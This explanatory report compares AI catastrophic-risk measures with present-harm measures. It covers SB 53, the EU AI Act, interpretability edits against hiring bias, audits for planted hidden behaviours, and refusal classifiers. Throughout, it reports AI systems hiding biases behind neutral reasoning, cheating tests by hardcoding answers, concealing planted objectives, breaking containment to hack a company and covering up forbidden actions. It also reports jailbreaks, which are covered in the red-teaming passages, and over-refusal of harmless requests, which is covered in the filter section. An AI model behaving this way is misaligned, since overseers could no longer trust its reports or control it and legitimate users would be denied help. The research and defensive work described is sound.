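# Where measures against AI catastrophe help or hinder measures against present harms

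## Two kinds of AI harm and how one measure can affect both

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Software that sorts job applications can disadvantage women or ethnic minorities, "nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and chatbots can give dangerous advice to people in distress. Many researchers also fear much larger harms, such as a model helping a small group build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Governments and companies have taken measures against both kinds of harm, often under separate laws and with separate specialists, but a measure against one kind can also affect the other. For example, a filter that blocks weapons instructions may also block a nurse's harmless question about poisons.

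A *catastrophic-risk mitigation* is a measure adopted mainly to make very large AI harms less likely, such as mass-casualty attacks or loss of human control. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents and preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A *present-harm mitigation* is a measure adopted mainly to reduce harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, abusive images and harm to users. Examples include testing a hiring tool for bias and banning nudification apps. Both definitions classify a measure by its purpose, though its effects sometimes surprise the people who adopted it.

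### Two laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is aimed almost entirely at catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which the law identifies as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have since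 enacted their own frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act is much wider. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Act binds providers, deployers (organisations that use AI systems, whether or not they built them), importers and distributors of AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its parts take effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed some of the dates in July 2026, so older accounts give those dates wrongly.

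| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for "high-risk" uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
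| Rules for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The dates that the Omnibus left unchanged are in the Act's closing articles, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the start of the new bans and the postponement. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). So in December 2026 the ban on nudification systems has only just begun to apply, and the part of the Act that deals most directly with discrimination in hiring will not apply for another year.

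### Where the line blurs

Fraud and hacking can be any size, which makes them hard to place on either side. The drafters of SB 53 had to draw a line anyway. In the text that AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

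- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that runs unsupervised and cheats a pension fund out of $5 million does a present harm. If it cheats a bank out of $1.2 billion by the same method, the harm is catastrophic in the law's sense. Five hundred separate $5 million scams would cost more than twice as much as the bank fraud, yet on a plain reading none of them is a billion-dollar incident. If a human swindler directs the model throughout, the theft clause does not apply however large the theft, because it covers only what a model does without meaningful oversight.

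In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The event looks like an early loss of control, but it was too small for the law to cover. Any numerical threshold will leave out some cases like this one, and how much that matters depends on whether another rule covers them.

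### AI safety, AI ethics and their quarrel

Two research communities have formed around the two kinds of harm. *AI safety* centres on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and *AI ethics* on fairness, accountability and social effects. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces AI safety to a 1990s mailing list of technology enthusiasts, the online forum LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI safety's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016. AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s out of research on bias, helped by 2016 findings of racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools. One of its leading figures is Timnit Gebru, a researcher Google fired in 2020. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle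 Häggström (2024) regards the difference as mostly one of emphasis, since both fields study what AI does to society and how to make it go well.

People working on AI's present harms and people working on AI catastrophe did not get on. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just joined OpenAI for a year, told an audience in Texas that he had recently thought the two groups' names were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks later. Its users soon found "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that got around the safeguards, and used them to extract recipes for methamphetamine and racist slurs. On 12 December the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by AI had the same problem, because the leading companies did not know how to control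 their systems.

Open letters in 2023 turned a dislike among academics into a public argument. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement, which did not ask AI labs to stop any work.

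Critics had started to reply before that second statement appeared. In mid-May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that science fiction was being presented as science, and that experts had been warning for years about risks that already existed. In June, an editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, took the same side. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

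Within weeks, Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*, counting the journal among critics who want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. In August, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, tried to reconcile the two sides. They argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction threats.

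Looking back in 2024, Häggström found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, despite having expected them from both sides. Häggström openly sympathizes with AI safety, and part of the evidence is what safety researchers say in conversation. The asymmetry may also reflect press coverage. If AI safety was getting most of the headlines in 2023, its members had little reason to complain about anyone else's.

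By late 2026 the picture of two camps is out of date. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, including accelerationists, who barely featured in the original quarrel and think the main danger is slowing AI down. Justen, whose guide runs to December 2025, finds that both older camps have broadened. AI safety has taken on job loss, child safety and the concentration of power in a few companies. AI ethics has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to current AI, with added grievances over energy, water and copyright. Justen's employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, and many ethics researchers might not recognise themselves in that description. The political change is easier to document. In July 2025 an attempt in the US Congress to punish states for regulating AI failed by 99 votes to 1, after both Steve Bannon and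 Elizabeth Warren had opposed it.

### Synergy, conflict and scope gap

Whether the camps get along is a separate question from whether their measures are compatible. A measure against one kind of harm can relate to the other kind in four ways.

- A *synergy* is a case where the measure also reduces the other harm. Engineers who make a chatbot harder to jailbreak, so that nobody can get nerve-agent recipes out of it, may also stop people from getting racist abuse out of it.
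- A *conflict* is a case where the measure increases the other harm, or takes away something that people need in order to reduce it. A company that scans all its users' conversations to find a would-be bomb-maker costs the rest of them some privacy.
- A *scope gap* is a case where the measure could cover both harms but its authors wrote it, or its operators run it, to cover only one. SB 53 obliges companies to report incidents to the state, but a serious privacy breach is not among the incidents that count.
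- Some measures have *no effect* on the other harm. Locking up a model's weights does nothing for an applicant whom a biased CV screener has rejected.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with concerns such as misinformation and privacy. Such a scope gap may be deliberate, since a narrow law is easier to pass and enforce. The term "scope gap" means only that a wider law was possible.

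One measure can fall under several of these headings. The jailbreak defence in the example is both a synergy and a conflict if it makes the chatbot refuse patients who ask about their own medicines. The relation can also change as AI improves. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that solutions to the safety problems of current systems, such as self-driving cars, could help with far more powerful systems if the solutions generalise, but could create a false sense of security if they work today and fail later. They also thought that fairness and accountability might become matters of survival once AI has enough influence over the world.

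Measures against one present harm can also worsen another, so a loss of privacy does not always come from guarding against catastrophe. Checking whether a system discriminates by ethnicity usually requires knowing the ethnicity of the people it has judged, and European privacy law treats such data as specially sensitive. The Digital Omnibus addresses this by letting more organisations process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

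### Measured, inferred or asserted

Claims of synergy and conflict vary widely in how well they are supported. An effect is *measured* if somebody compared outcomes with and without the measure, or before and after it. It is *inferred from a mechanism* if somebody explained step by step why the measure should have the effect, but nobody has checked that it does. It is *only asserted* if nobody has offered a comparison or an explanation. These labels apply to each harm separately, because a measure's effect on one may be measured while its effect on the other is only asserted.

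The complaint that AI safety takes the oxygen from AI ethics doesn't explain how this happens. Häggström describes one way it could. If the attention and money available for AI's social effects are fixed, whatever one field gains the other loses. Häggström also describes a rival mechanism, in which alarm about extinction makes people care more about AI's effects in general, and some of the new attention and money goes to ethics. Both are plausible and they predict opposite results, so reasoning alone cannot decide between them. Researchers have since looked for evidence in surveys, experiments and funding data.

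Most measurements track a proxy for the harm. A lower bias score in a laboratory test is encouraging, but it does not show that hiring decisions have become fairer. The problem is worse for catastrophes, which are rare or have never happened, so nobody can count how many a measure prevented. Researchers instead count things such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a test, and must infer whether the world is safer as a result. A measure's drawbacks for people today are much easier to observe. A comparison that admits only measured effects will therefore tend to show the drawbacks of a catastrophic-risk mitigation and miss most of its intended benefits.

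## Interpretability tools that reduce hiring bias and search for hidden behaviour

Interpretability is a set of methods for reading or changing a model's internal computation to explain or control its behaviour. AI safety researchers want these methods because a dangerous model might behave well whenever anyone tests it. They are looking for *hidden behaviour*, a tendency or objective that a model acts on but does not disclose when asked. The same methods can find and neutralise the part of the computation that responds to a job applicant's race, so interpretability could help against both catastrophe and present harms. Researchers have tested both uses and measured the results.

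### Anti-bias instructions and realistic job applications

Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen applicants. The easiest way to protect against discrimination is to tell the model in its prompt (the text it receives) to ignore race and gender. Early tests suggested this was enough. Researchers gave a model pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name or pronouns, and adding the instruction nearly eliminated the gap between groups.

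Those tests left out most of what a real employer would put in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added some of this information. They gave models real CVs from the information technology sector, along with the name, location and culture description of a company such as Meta or General Motors, taken from its public careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Every prompt still included one of four anti-bias instructions, the longest of which was a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

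The gaps came back. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 percentage points in the simple test to 11 with Meta's details added. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models in mid-2025, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points, which means that if 50 of 100 applicants in one group got an interview, 62 of 100 in the other group would get one with the same CVs. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the top-10% instruction brought it back. An employer who had tested one wording could not have relied on the result for another.

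Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's company description caused the gap, so they deleted it and reran the test, but the gap stayed about the same size. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two much smaller models and found different patterns. Google's Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, while Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B hired Asian applicants at a rate more than 25 percentage points higher than White applicants. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model, and perhaps on its post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Both studies count any gap between equally qualified groups as bias, whichever group gains.

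Anti-bias instructions could also backfire in the small models. A plain request not to discriminate raised Gemma's inequality score in the hiring task by 137%. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma that it was "very important" to ignore race, it rejected every applicant for every job, which treated applicants equally but made its decisions useless to an employer.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. Many models can write out the steps leading to an answer, called a *chain of thought*, and some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of biased models for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Again they found no mention of race or gender, and the model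 gave neutral-sounding grounds each time. Karvonen and Marks think that written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach the answer. Screening a CV is easy enough that a model can decide without relying on the reasoning it writes.

### How the edit works

One can also change the model's computation instead of instructing it. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an *activation*. In Gemma 2B the list has 2,048 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space.

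Many concepts correspond roughly to a *direction* in this space, so that texts with more of the concept have activations further along it. An activation's distance along a direction is its *projection*. For an activation v and a direction u of length 1, the projection is v·u, which is the sum of each entry of v multiplied by the matching entry of u.

Karvonen and Marks used *affine concept editing*, a method that Thomas Marshall and two colleagues had worked out while studying why models refuse requests. It has five steps at each layer:

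1. **Group means.** Run the model on many texts about two groups, such as White and Black applicants, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. **Whitened difference.** Subtract r₂ from r₁ and divide each entry by its standard deviation, the amount by which that entry typically varies. Without the division, a few entries that vary widely for unrelated reasons could dominate the result.
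3. **Unit vector.** Rescale the result to length 1. This is u, the direction that separates the groups.
4. **Midpoint.** Project both averages onto u and take the value halfway between them: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
5. **Edit.** Whenever the model processes a new application, replace each activation v with v' = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average projection is 3 for one group and −1 for the other. The midpoint b is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1. An activation with a projection of 2.5 is 1.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5u and leaves a projection of 1. An activation with a projection of −0.5 also ends up at 1, so the two applicants' activations no longer differ along this direction.

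A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the effect on everything else. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.5, 2.75). The projection is 0.3 + 2.2 = 2.5, as before. Subtracting 1.5u gives v' = (−0.4, 1.55), whose projection is −0.24 + 1.24 = 1. Both numbers have changed, but the part of v at right angles to u has not, so if the model encodes years of experience there, that information is preserved.

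Karvonen and Marks made the edit for both race and gender at every layer and every token. If the two directions overlap, each subtraction slightly disturbs the other, so the result is close to the two midpoints but not exactly on them. A simpler method sets the projection to zero. In the worked example, zero is three units from one group's average and one unit from the other's, so every applicant would look more like the second group. In early trials, this method damaged Google's Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

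### What the edit achieved and what it cost

After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit worked on real CVs and company details even though Karvonen and Marks had computed the directions only from short, AI-written scenarios.

The edit also worked on indirect clues. In one test the CVs were anonymous but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are predominantly White. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap. The colleges differ in prestige as well as race, but a direction built from explicit racial signals would hardly have helped if race played no part. An employer who only deletes names from CVs would miss this kind of bias.

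To see what else the edit damaged, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss is trivial for the first two models and noticeable for the last. In settings where the models had initially shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

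An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan was less successful. They looked for a set of directions that together represented race, 500 in Gemma 2B. Averaging applicants' values along those directions cut the model's bias by 37 to 57%. Directions found in a university admissions task also reduced bias in hiring, but changing the format of the admissions prompt could make the method fail. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is hard to tell why the later one generalised better.

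Karvonen and Marks measured the reduction in bias in simulated interview decisions, a proxy for real hiring. Most of the simulations lacked detailed job descriptions, and no employer took part. The comparisons covered only Black and White applicants, and only men and women. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit only to models with downloadable weights. A company that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot change the model's activations, and neither can an outside auditor without access to its internals.

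AI safety funding helped pay for this research. Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Marks works at Anthropic. Here, that funding and a method developed in studies of refusals contributed to work on fairness.

### Searching for behaviour that nobody has named

Unlike Karvonen and Marks, an investigator worried about hidden behaviour usually doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much interpretability helps such an investigator. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to disclose it when asked. One model had a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. Others flattered the user or tried to make the user emotionally attached. These last two behaviours would count as present harms in a real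 chatbot, so a tool that finds them helps address present harms as well as catastrophic risks.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

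| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many AI-written passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what the target predicts a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" of the target's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the target model to produce a wide variety of text, without examining its internals. The five tools that do examine internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but on targets with the stronger training against disclosure, the agent scored 3 to 4 points lower with them than with ordinary chat. Nobody knows which of these groups a future dangerous model would resemble.

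Internal tools helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent detected the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one of the easier targets. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into a short list of labelled features, raised that to 8. The features it listed related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the conversational tools each raised the count to 15.

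Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the agent failed to use it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only reproduced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honest statements to the target's activations, made investigations worse. Targets often responded by admitting to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the agent then investigated these false leads.

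A more capable agent might benefit more from the internal tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tool design to matter less as agents improve. But the planted behaviours came from a few rounds of narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerged gradually over the whole of training. The success rates may therefore be higher than they would be for real hidden behaviour.

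### Medical models with planted biases

In medicine, a bias audit and a search for hidden behaviour can be the same task. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three demographic biases in versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers medical questions. One set of models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then saw ten of a model's answers, asked its own questions and described any bias it found. The auditor was told that the model might be biased, but not how. A separate model graded the description from 1 to 5.

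Across 163 biased models, racial bias was the easiest for the auditor to identify and age bias the hardest. Most of the difference seems to come from how often the models' written reasoning revealed the bias. When a model gave a biased answer, its reasoning explicitly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. The auditor also did better on models whose reasoning revealed more. Nobody had trained these models to conceal their biases, yet the age bias usually went unmentioned, much like the hiring biases that Karvonen and Marks found.

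All three internal tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped the auditor with race, where it needed help least. In one case the auditor used the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that turns activations into lists of related words. The model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man, and the lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor concluded that the model was underdosing Asian patients. Without the lens, it had only described unsound medical advice in general terms.

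In the age test, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21. Asked about a patient taking valproic acid, the steered model wrote about lithium, a drug that was not in the case. In one attempt, the auditor used its whole budget on a theory about bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

These experiments measure how well an auditor can describe a bias, and Wang and colleagues did not try to remove any. Removing a bias might be harder in medicine than in hiring. A recruiter has no legitimate use for an applicant's race, but age and sex affect what treatment a patient needs, and some young patients do need aggressive treatment. An edit that made all patients look the same age to the model could remove the bias but lead to worse treatment.

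### Behaviour that arises naturally

Planted behaviours have a weakness as evidence, because real models acquire theirs in ordinary training. In August 2026 Karvonen and Marks, this time with two of Marks's colleagues at Anthropic, published a test on natural behaviour, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). They collected odd responses that models gave to prompts drawn mainly from real user conversations, then changed details of the prompts to find the cause.

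In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain some animation code, and it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

The researchers turned thousands of such findings into a prediction test. A second AI model read the original conversation and estimated whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model that answers questions about activations, or a model that describes them in prose. A tool that explained the behaviour should have improved the predictions, but none did. The result held for both models studied and for predictors from three companies.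 It also held after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant detail of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tool work better on planted quirks than on natural behaviours. Narrow training can leave a concept active inside the model even when nothing in the conversation has brought it up, so an investigator can look for concepts that the conversation doesn't explain. The prompt often causes a natural behaviour, and in that case the concept is expected to be active, so finding it reveals little.

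This is serious evidence against the tools as explanations. It is not evidence against the internal edit that two of the researchers involved had earlier shown to work, because the test let predictors read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Researchers could also confirm the cause of every behaviour in the test by rewriting the prompt. That check may not be possible in the cases that worry safety researchers most, such as a model that behaves well because it has silently recognised a test.

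### Finding unstated biases from outside

Auditors may be able to find a bias missing from a model's written reasoning without examining its internals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search. One AI model reads about 30 applications and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. The system then writes versions of many applications with and without each attribute, and collects the target model's decisions on both. Among the pairs with different outcomes, it checks whether significantly more favour one version. Finally, it discards any attribute that the target model cited as a reason in more than 30% of those pairs, because the search is for biases the model doesn't disclose.

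Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models in hiring, loan approval and university admissions. It found known gender and race biases, always in favour of women and minorities, and other biases that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a software job that did not require it. Other models favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or had better English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved otherwise identical loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In most cases where religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited only the applicant's finances.

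The hiring gaps were generally 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 that Karvonen and Marks found. The models in this study always reasoned before deciding, which tends to shrink the gap, and the statistical tests were strict enough to miss weak effects. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply secret biases, and the search caught 34 of the 40.

That is a far better rate than any tool achieved on AuditBench, but the task was much narrower. Every decision was a yes or a no, and the answer had to depend on something in the application. The search cannot find an attribute that the first model never proposes. It also cannot determine whether a preference is unfair. Someone still has to judge that, because a lender might have a defensible reason to consider some attributes that a model does not mention.

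Testing a model from outside can detect much of its hiring bias. The case for interpretability is stronger for correcting the bias, because instructions telling models to avoid it proved so unreliable.

### Why a known attribute is easier to remove than an unknown objective

Editing how a model represents race and gender requires labelled texts. A researcher can sort texts into those about White applicants and those about Black applicants, average the model's activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Someone who suspects that a model has a secret objective, but doesn't know what it is, can't sort texts this way. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agents could test a guess fairly easily but struggled to come up with the right one.

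Researchers can also easily check whether a hiring bias is gone by swapping the names on applications and comparing the number of interviews offered. They can't test for an unknown objective this way because they don't know what to measure, and a model that behaves well after an edit may not have met the situation that triggers the hidden behaviour.

Removing an attribute also requires less understanding than explaining its effect. Karvonen and Marks did not have to work out how race influenced a decision, because removing the signal blocks every route that depends on it. An explanation has to identify the route, which was missing from the tools' output in the August test. A screening model can also work without race, whereas a dangerous objective might rely on abilities that a model's developers want to keep, such as planning.

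The success in hiring is weak evidence that interpretability will prevent a catastrophe, because it shows only that researchers can stop a specified attribute from affecting a narrow decision. The hope that they will search a more capable model and find an objective they didn't know to look for still rests mainly on a theory of how the tools would work. Tests in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in models give this hope mixed support.

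### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had tried to use interpretability against social bias before the hiring study. In an earlier demonstration, researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude 3 Sonnet started talking about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested whether turning features up or down could make the model fairer. One feature responded to awareness of gender bias, and one prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Durmus and colleagues (2024) reproduce the prompt in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*.

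The results were mixed. According to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, the researchers tested 29 features related to social bias. Steering sometimes had unintended effects, but a feature for neutrality lowered bias in nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), however, describes the same experiment as reducing biases at the expense of performance. The later hiring edit may have done less damage partly because it only cancels a difference between groups, whereas turning up a feature pushes the model towards something.

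On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into components and working out how these interact. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

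Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions in a run of incidents, and investigators wanted to know why.

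Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the August test, where a tool of this type was among the three that did not help.

A monitor that could reliably detect unstated reasons would also help rejected job applicants. The models in the hiring study gave respectable reasons for decisions that depended on race. When an AI agent covers up its actions, its written account likewise omits the real cause. The benefit to applicants is so far inferred from how the monitors work. It would also require someone to run them on hiring decisions, which will not happen if developers use them only to look for sabotage and cyberattacks.

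## Safety training and filters that refuse harmless requests or shift bias

Tools that read a model's internals are not yet reliable enough to prevent misuse, so developers depend mainly on simpler defences. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, and they add filters that block some requests it would otherwise answer. Both defences can affect people who mean no harm, and post-training may also change how a model treats job applicants.

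### How a filter sorts requests

A filter is usually a *classifier*, an AI model that scores how likely a text is to be dangerous. The developer picks a cut-off, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. A *false positive* is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of all harmless texts that it flags. *Over-refusal* means refusing or blocking a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. It can come from a filter or from the model's own training.

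Suppose a classifier gives a danger score of 0.6 to a nurse's question about fatal doses of a painkiller, and 0.5 to a disguised request for a nerve-agent recipe. With a cut-off of 0.7 the system answers both, and with a cut-off of 0.4 it blocks both. No cut-off blocks the recipe and answers the nurse, because the nurse's question has the higher score. A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous requests only by blocking more harmless ones too, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both kinds of mistake.

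When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. For example, if 100 of a million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones will block about 1,000 harmless requests. More than nine in ten of its blocks will be mistakes. A developer may still think this worthwhile if one of the 95 could have led to a mass-casualty attack.

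### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows things like naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, but blocks help with things like purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. A language model writes example questions and answers of both kinds. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises the examples, and the filters are trained on the results.

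One classifier screens the user's prompt. Another scores Claude's answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes a cut-off. The researchers tried many combinations of cut-offs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

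An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by about 183 active participants, who could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could hardly have offered it to the public.

The researchers then expanded the constitution's description of allowed content, added training data and reset the cut-offs. The improved filters refused about 1.74% of traffic when they covered all four types of weapon. A version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. In automated tests of that version, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

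A year later, a successor system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) judged each answer together with its question, because attackers had learned to have Claude answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. It also added a *probe*, a simple calculation on the guarded model's own activations. Because the probe takes almost no extra compute, it can screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more compute-intensive classifier.

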